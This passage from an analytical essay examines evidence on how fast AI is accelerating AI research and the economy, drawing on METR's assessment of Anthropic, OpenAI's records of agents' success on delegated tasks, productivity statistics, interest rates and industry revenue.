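| Survey | How much people think AI helps, across all their work | People may be wrong, even about the direction | About three months for METR's survey |

Human grading accounts for much of the cost of the benchmarks. RLI requires three judgements of about 11 minutes each on 240 projects, or roughly 140 hours for each model. GDPval's full procedure requires nine comparisons of over an hour each on 220 tasks, or about 2,000 hours. A large team can do this in a week or two, but it is expensive. APEX-Agents avoids most of the expense by using an AI judge, which is suitable only because its criteria are fairly objective.

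A six-month delay is long because, at the latest pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete more than triples in that time. Surveys are faster and cheaper, and companies can easily run them internally, but someone has to check how accurate the answers are. METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same measure from the same people. Another such comparison would show whether people still overestimate AI's help as much as they did then, but researchers would first have to find enough people willing to work without AI.

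## Measurements from inside AI companies

Outside researchers struggle to find people who will work without AI, but AI companies have other evidence about how much it helps. They know how their unreleased models score on tests, which jobs their researchers hand to AI agents, and how often the agents succeed. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that drew on the company's private data, and OpenAI published records of its own research. Anthropic's data suggest that its models are improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These findings are compatible, but people have drawn very different forecasts from them.

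### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

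METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement for much of the argument. Even the full evidence might not be conclusive, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

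METR also disclosed problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

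### How much faster the index rose

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
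| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brings nearly two years of progress at the old rate. The 95% interval covers statistical noise under one method of analysis, while the range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the method. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the index covers well-specified tasks, whose link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

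Including unreleased models changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 times to 1.9. He says that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

The internal models are evidence against a jump alone, but they are consistent with a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a single jump brings later milestones forward by a fixed amount, whereas a steeper slope brings each milestone forward by more than the last.

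### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life".

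Another possible cause is reasoning training, in which developers reward a model for working through problems successfully. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this kind of training. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they weren't good enough. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic might simply have had the same speed-up a year later.

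This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes all developers, since OpenAI's faster progress is already in the earlier period. METR gives two other possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Future data could help separate the causes. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so if agents are responsible for Anthropic's acceleration, the progress of OpenAI's models should accelerate a second time. If reasoning training was responsible, there is no reason to expect this. METR's view deserves extra weight because it has seen evidence about the cause that nostalgebraist has not, but outsiders can't check how strong that evidence is.

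### Anthropic's own risk reports

In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found fault with how the company measured AI's effect on its research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6.

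Part of Anthropic's case came from a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more basic objection was that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

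Brinsa reports that in the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered a higher figure plausible, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

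Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "about two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

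Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace of progress has doubled, or the company expects it to double, and AI is plausibly the cause. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A forecast can therefore trigger the policy before the measurements are clear, which is useful because they are so noisy.

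### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more, and her rough estimate is tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her estimate has several steps, and we can check how much it depends on each one.

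Cotra starts from *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better methods. Suppose training compute and better methods each contributed half of the earlier progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. In general, if the overall pace rises by a factor of $A$ and methods contributed a share $s$ of the earlier progress, methods must improve faster by a factor of

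$$f = 1 + \frac{A - 1}{s}.$$

Cotra estimates that $f$ is 2.5 to 3 for a doubling, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes that when the index rises twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast in proportional terms. That may be roughly right, but the index's scale comes from benchmark scores, and saturated benchmarks could distort that scale.

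The next step concerns how researchers find better methods. They need their own labour $L$ and computing power $K$ for experiments, and Cotra combines the two with a standard economic formula:

$$\text{pace of discovery} = L^{a}K^{1-a}.$$

She treats labour and computing power as equally important, so $a$ = 0.5. If $K$ stays on its old path, making discovery $f$ times as fast requires $f^2$ times as much labour, which is 4 to 9 times as much for $f$ between 2 and 3.

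The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting estimate. The table below applies the formulas to METR's figures, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that methods contributed half of the earlier progress.

| Overall pace, relative to before | Pace of better methods due to AI | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 3 times |
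| 2 times | 2.6 times | 7 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

METR would not be surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times, so even if every other assumption is right, its assessment is compatible with labour speeding up by anywhere from 2 to 18 times.

The weight on labour, $a$, matters about as much. Doubling the overall pace takes a fourfold speed-up of labour if $a$ is 0.7, but about a 24-fold speed-up if $a$ is 0.3. Experiments also use computing power separately from training, so $K$ may have grown faster even if training compute did not. If researchers had 1.5 times as much computing power for experiments as the old trend implied, the sevenfold speed-up in the table would fall to 4.5.

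The final step accounts for the fact that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so keeping up a faster pace takes ever more research effort. Suppose effort previously had to grow by 50% a year to keep the pace steady. At 2.6 times the old pace, six months yields discoveries that would once have taken almost 16 months, which puts the company about 0.8 years ahead of the old trend. It then needs 1.5^0.8, or about 1.4, times as much effort as that trend would have supplied. If all of the extra effort comes from labour, the speed-up has to be 1.9 times as large, which raises the estimate from 7 to 13. Cotra reaches about 10 with a less exact calculation and says substantially more or less is plausible.

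She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Such reports are weak support, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Mythos was announced in spring 2026, estimated a speed-up of only about 1.6 times for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. That figure covers engineering rather than all research, and the models have improved greatly since. Still, a rise from 1.6 to 10 in about half a year would be extraordinary, which is a reason to look for direct evidence of it.

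Cotra compares the tenfold figure to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and being able to think, read and write ten times as fast. Giving each researcher the output of a team of ten would be a smaller gain, because ten people get in each other's way.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

The amount of code that researchers write looks like more direct evidence. Kwa started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged each day and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. In the simplest model, Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps only with coding. Research output is then the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research per person.

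Surprisingly, Kwa's estimate stays fairly close to 2.8 regardless of how well code is assumed to substitute for other work. If code is an excellent substitute for thinking, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and part of the eightfold increase will come from the extra hours. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time to other work, so AI must be making them enormously faster during the little coding they still do.

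But AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers with data for both conditions wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the square root of that is 2.1.

Researchers also write code they would never have bothered with before. A chart that takes five minutes may be worth making even if it hardly affects a decision, and people may write extra code because it has become fun. The increase in code then overstates the gain in research. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output still rose to 8 times that level in mid-2026. Kwa guesses that, overall, coding agents have made researchers about 2.5 times as productive,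 but others at METR disagree with the modelling.

We can also apply Cotra's steps to Kwa's figure in reverse order. If labour and computing power matter equally, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make discoveries about 1.7 (√2.8) times as fast. If better methods account for half of progress, eight times the code would then make models improve only about 30% faster. The code figures don't contradict a doubling, because they are several months older than METR's assessment and cover only help with coding.

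### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI measured how often agents succeed at the jobs its researchers give them, which is closer to measuring research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

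The September post in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company judged success. An AI agent classified past sessions, and OpenAI used the estimated time a person would need as a proxy for difficulty. The results left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose the classifier could not judge 30% of sessions and 46% of the rest succeeded. The true rate could then be anywhere from 32%, if every uncertain session failed, to 62%, if every one succeeded.

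Over the six months before the September post, researchers also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Success without help is therefore a much stricter standard than success overall, and we should be careful not to compare the two.

Changes in what researchers delegate can bias the trend in either direction. As agents improve, people trust them with harder tasks, which can hide progress. In an invented example, 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks delegated in March are routine and 20% are difficult. Agents succeed at 27% of the routine tasks and 7% of the difficult ones, for an average of 23%. By October those rates have risen to 70% and 30%, but 60% of the tasks are now difficult, so the average is 46%. With the March mix of tasks, it would have been 62%.

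Researchers can also learn which jobs suit agents and give them more of those jobs, which makes progress look faster. If agents only monitored training runs and wrote inference code, with success rates of 79% and 25%, every shift of 10 percentage points towards monitoring would raise the average success rate by 5.4 points, even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI says monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. A company could remove both biases by rerunning a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model, although real projects are hard to restore to their earlier state.

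OpenAI's other records mostly measure activity. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 a day in the November figures. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. Researchers presumably run so many agents because they find them useful, but the company bears the cost and pays less than list price. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI cautions that its computing power had grown too.

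OpenAI's researchers were posting fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and the company knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. One team had stopped holding help sessions. These changes may be more convincing evidence than lines of code, because nobody had a reason to cut requests or help sessions for the sake of the numbers, so they are less likely to change without a real change in the work. They suggest that agents had removed one bottleneck, which was fixing problems with research infrastructure. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people continued to set the research priorities.

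### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam considers these records the real-world check that forecasters had lacked. Using an 80% success rate, he compares them with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He includes both companies because Google has begun to publish similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

| Benchmark or forecast | Times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon | Times longer than Google's |
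|---|---|---|
| Horizon estimated for the company's own model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Horizon estimated for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing it by the two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Agents at both companies therefore succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person only about ten minutes.

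This fits OpenAI's other results better than it may seem to. If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's tests, a 46% success rate on tasks of around 2.8 hours (the geometric mean of two and four hours) implies a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, so OpenAI's agents could complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and still fail about a fifth of the tasks that take a person 13 minutes.

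The benchmark figures are less direct, since most are estimates rather than METR measurements of the models in question. Naam estimates a model's horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the past relationship between index scores and METR's horizons. The ratios also depend heavily on the choice of model. Matching each company with its own model gives ratios of 33 and 41, while using the best models available gives ratios about four times as large. The smaller ratios are the fairer comparison, because they hold the model fixed and change only the kind of work.

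### Three objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists in an addendum to his essay is that the index might not be the ideal measure. His comparison with *AI 2027* avoids the index, but that scenario was a forecast, so a large ratio there shows only that the forecast was wrong. METR's direct measurements are a better check. They suggest that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks about a working week long. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours inferred from OpenAI's records. There is therefore a large gap even without the index, though the index may exaggerate it.

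Another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so that those two companies' records don't show the best that AI can do. This would weaken the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's agents with the best models anywhere, but would have little effect on the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare them with the company's own model. Naam's essay uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether its agents are much better at real research.

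The objection about impossible tasks casts the most doubt on the exact ratios. Nearly every task in METR's suite has a known solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to get an unworkable idea to work, or to use data it has no permission to open. Such failures don't reflect the agent's skill, and they lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

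We can estimate the effect from OpenAI's figures. If 15% of the delegated tasks at every length were impossible, the 80% success rate at 12 minutes would be 94% on the possible tasks, and the 46% rate at 2.8 hours would be 54%. A curve through those two points reaches 80% at about 49 minutes, four times the original 12, which would reduce the ratio from 33 to about 8.

Errors in the human times could shrink the ratio further. METR's times are probably too long for experts who already know a project, as OpenAI's researchers do. If METR's horizons were too long by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated, and 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the ratio would be about 3.5. This is only an example, because nobody has shown that either correction is this large.

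Some gap is still likely because, as Naam points out, benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade. OpenAI's results for monitoring and for inference code also differ widely, so no single horizon describes all research. A 27-hour benchmark horizon does not mean that an agent can reliably take over three days of a researcher's work.

### Is the gap growing?

Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which matters more for forecasting. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, benchmarks will overstate how fast AI is improving at real research, as well as how good it already is.

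OpenAI's results for longer tasks are more mixed. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in the seven months from March to October. If the slope of the success curve stayed at the value METR found for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 5.7-fold, doubling every 2.8 months. With a steeper curve, in which success falls off faster as tasks get longer, the horizon would have doubled every 4.6 months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, lies between the two.

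These results could both be right if agents got better at long tasks but kept failing on some short ones. Those failures would persist if they came from impossible requests, missing permissions or vague instructions, which a more capable model can't fix. Naam's trend also covers only four months, and most of the gain on longer tasks may have come before June. Changes in delegation affect both trends, as they do all of OpenAI's records, so the trends are too uncertain to show whether benchmarks and real research are diverging.

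Anthropic's models could also be improving twice as fast while agents remain unreliable at research. Progress can speed up if agents take over monitoring, debugging and routine experiments, even though people must still check the results and choose the ideas. A low success rate matters less when failures are easy to spot and a researcher can run several attempts at once. Even a high success rate on delegated tasks would not speed up research much if the tasks nobody delegates were the bottleneck. Neither METR's index nor OpenAI's success rate can show which tasks those are.

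### What companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They argue that no single metric is perfect but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. Some of the fourteen address the gaps in the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Metric | What it could add | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance | A direct measure of how fast methods are improving | Companies may need to train and test extra models |
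| Results of people alone, AI alone, and both together | Whether people still add anything | Recruiting skilled people is expensive |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work is becoming the bottleneck | Time-tracking raises privacy concerns |
| How computing power is divided among activities | Whether more of it goes to running agents | Companies must classify its use |
| Share of AI-made work that later proves faulty | Whether faster output comes with hidden errors | Companies must label and follow each output |
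| Actions that AI may take without human approval | How far people trust it with important work | Permissions are spread across teams and change often |

The first metric would make Cotra's calculation much easier to check, because it measures how fast methods improve, without using the index. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.

Data on how a company divides its computing power could show whether its researchers had more available for experiments. Chan and colleagues think companies could report this fairly easily, along with researcher headcount and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Outsiders can already make rough estimates of headcount and computing use from public sources.

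Any of these numbers can mislead on its own. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on computing power may be replacing researchers with agents, or it may be training larger models. If headcount also fell and researchers reported spending most of their time reviewing AI's work, automation would be the more likely explanation. Similarly, Chan and colleagues would be much more worried about AI making high-stakes decisions if the faults in its work were also increasing.

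OpenAI's November post already reports some of these measurements, including researchers' time, their views on AI, and the cost of agents relative to human labour. For the most sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but an industry total could not have shown nostalgebraist's observation that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up about a year apart.

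## What economic statistics show

Governments publish economic statistics on a fixed schedule, whatever the results, while AI companies choose what to publish about their research. These statistics also come close to measuring one of the main things that proxies are meant to track, AI's effects on output, jobs and wages. However, AI has to pass through several stages before it affects the statistics, and some of its effects never appear in them.

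### How AI reaches the figures

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes the usual sequence for a technology with many uses. The technology gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and productivity and jobs measurably change only later. Adoption is slow partly because firms that want AI to handle a whole process have to connect it to their own systems. Even then, speeding up one task by 10% may gain a firm little if another step is the bottleneck.

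Statisticians miss other gains because of how they measure output. They often infer a service's output from its revenue. Suppose a translation agency uses AI to do the same work for a tenth of the price. Its revenue falls by 90%, and unless the official price index captures the whole price cut, the statistics will show a drop in output that never happened. GDP also leaves out what users gain beyond what they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts this gain from generative AI at $172 billion a year for US consumers by early 2026, or roughly half a percent of US output.

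Statistical agencies revise their early estimates of growth as fuller data arrive, so a small acceleration can disappear months after it was first announced. AI's effects might well be small enough for this to matter. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a "modest" scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so it would take years of data to distinguish this scenario from one in which AI had no effect.

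### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can fall when firms adopt a valuable technology. Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that firms divert resources to reorganisation and learning, which the statistics don't count as output. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because productivity dips before rising above its original level.

Suppose true output, including the uncounted work of retraining and reorganising, grows by 4% a year, and each year firms move another 2% of their total effort into that work. Measured output grows by only about 1.9%. Once firms stop moving more effort, measured growth returns to 4%, although the technology has not changed. In a gradual takeoff, the dip could last for years because each new generation of AI may give firms a reason to reorganise again.

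Imas thinks the economy may be on the descending part of the curve, but productivity growth would also be weak if AI weren't very useful. US productivity growth has recently risen, though *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of the rise came before generative AI spread. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, immigration policy also contributed by removing many workers from less productive sectors such as farming and construction. This raises the national average without making anyone more productive.

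Comparing industries is more informative than following the national average. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in industries with more exposure to AI, but the trends have been fairly steady over time, so the difference may have nothing to do with AI. A widening gap between industries would be better evidence of an effect from AI.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2021) proposed six signs of an approaching economic singularity and concluded that it was not near. Several of the signs are based on the idea that machines would replace workers in production. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that if machines could do all production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall.

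The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of the six tests for its Takeoff Tracker, which it has since renamed the Transformation Tracker.

| Nordhaus's test | Kept? | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | No | Timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes | |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | |
| The ratio of capital to output rises, perhaps at an accelerating rate | No | It could move in either direction |
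| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Yes | |
| More productivity growth escapes the standard accounts | No | Nobody publishes regular estimates |

The capital-to-output ratio is ambiguous because it could rise at first, if firms accumulate computers and robots before these raise output much, and fall later, if each machine produces far more. The lab hopes to add the last test once its own project on unmeasured benefits can supply the data.

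### The tracker's twelve indicators

The lab expanded the three remaining tests and added measures of growth, interest rates and energy. These were the readings on 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain) | Neutral |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral |
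| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share of the cost of electronics, through the whole supply chain | Neutral |
| The highest such share in any sector | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Strong |
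| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The supply-chain measures trace each dollar spent on a product to the workers and capital owners who ultimately receive it. If capital's share reached 100%, machines could make the product and all its parts without human labour.

In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong. In July, it changed only one rating, moving real interest rates from neutral to mild. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in either month.

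### How the tracker sets its thresholds

To rate an indicator, the lab estimates what it would probably have done without a transformation:

1. Fit a straight trend to the data, usually from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high or low values to persist.
2. Use that trend to simulate many alternative histories, and fit a new trend to each. This allows for error in the original estimate.
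3. From each new trend, simulate values for the years after 2019.
4. Compare the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated averages.

A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

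The simulations, however, hold the old trend flat at its 2010 level instead of continuing it. The lab chose this so that a long, persistent rise would count as evidence and an indicator that had been falling would have to recover before it counted.

This choice greatly affects the results. For example, a hypothetical share that has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997, and usually strays about 1 point from its trend, would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026 without ever having accelerated. Ignoring error in the estimated trend, the 95th percentile would be only about 1.6 points above the 2010 level. The share would have passed that percentile around 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and would still count as strong evidence today.

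The lab describes both of the tracker's strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in fixed assets, as continuing their historical upward trends. They may be evidence of a long process of automation to which AI now contributes, but they aren't evidence that anything changed when generative AI arrived. Capital's share can also rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms. A better test for an effect of AI would be to extend the pre-2020 trend and check whether the share has since risen faster.

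One of the mild readings, information-processing equipment's share of business equipment, is weak for a different reason. The share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only returned to its level in the early 2000s, when no economic transformation followed.

### How often would an indicator cross by chance?

With twelve indicators, false alarms are likely, so a single mild or strong reading is almost no evidence of a real change. If none of the indicators had really changed since 2010 and all were independent, each would have a 5% chance of a strong reading and a 20% chance of a mild or strong one. The chance of at least one strong reading among the twelve would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, and the chance of at least one mild or strong reading would be 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%.

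Six indicators crossed in July, and six or more would do so by chance only about 2% of the time. But two of the six have long upward trends. Four of the other ten indicators crossed, and at least that many would do so by chance about 12% of the time. The indicators also aren't independent. Output and labour productivity tend to rise together, as do energy use and electricity generation, so crossings tend to cluster. The lab updates the tracker every month, so each indicator has repeated chances to cross.

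### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Most of the tracker's indicators can only move once AI has changed the economy, but interest rates could in theory move years earlier. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that people who expect AI to cause human extinction also have less reason to save. A standard approximation for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

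$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + p - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma^2.$$

Here $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the growth they expect in their consumption, and $\gamma$ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. $p$ is the yearly chance of an event that would make savings worthless, and $\sigma$ is uncertainty about growth, which encourages saving. If $\gamma$ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% raises the real rate by 6 percentage points.

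In their original essay, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. They later compared countries and found that medium-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth and where growth was faster. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

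### What interest rates did when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

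In the simple model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered $p$ by 0.098 points. Investors are unlikely to see AI progress as bad for growth, and there are other explanations for the lower yields. The gains from AI might go mainly to people who own shares, so the typical buyer of government bonds would expect lower consumption growth. Wealthy people might also save most of their gains, partly in bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that better growth prospects make government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which the risk-free rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

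Interest rates have nevertheless risen over the longer term. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, study the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but much of the rise came before ChatGPT. In the three-day windows around 26 AI releases, four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained.

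This method would miss anything that investors learned outside those windows. AI could be raising rates gradually, for instance, as companies borrow to build data centres. A columnist for Reuters argues that AI investment is a large part of why yields are rising, but an oil shock and inflation were also pushing them up. The tracker's July change to "mild" is therefore weak evidence of transformation. As long as economists disagree about whether good news on AI should raise or lower rates, we can infer little from a movement in either direction.

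### Revenue and investment

Revenue is a faster indicator. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers presumably pay more only when AI is more useful to them. He finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

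A change in the mix of companies could account for all of this apparent acceleration. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd notes that Anthropic may slow down once it can no longer take market share from OpenAI.

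Growth rates over short periods can mislead too. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to 81-fold growth over a year. Todd doubts that this pace could last, because there isn't enough computing power. Revenue can also understate AI's value, since competition from free models keeps prices down.

The price of computing power might be a useful additional measure. Todd argues that the price should rise towards the value of the work AI can do with that computing power. It had been falling by about 30% a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30% in four months. But the price can also rise because chips are scarce, and Carollo and colleagues report that demand for some data-centre components has outpaced production.

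Investment changes before revenue does, because companies have to build data centres before they can sell the services that run in them. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarises a study of the five largest cloud companies, which invested about $380 billion in 2025 and were on course for $755 billion in 2026. In the study's model, this spending would be justified if average economic growth rose from 2% to 7%, but the companies could be wrong to expect that growth.

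The investment figures are also hard to interpret. Soto and colleagues point out that the figures include spending unrelated to AI but increasingly miss data centres that companies lease. Investment also does not add to GDP one for one. If a US company buys $1 billion of imported servers, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion. Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP, so the purchase itself adds nothing to it.

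### Adoption and use

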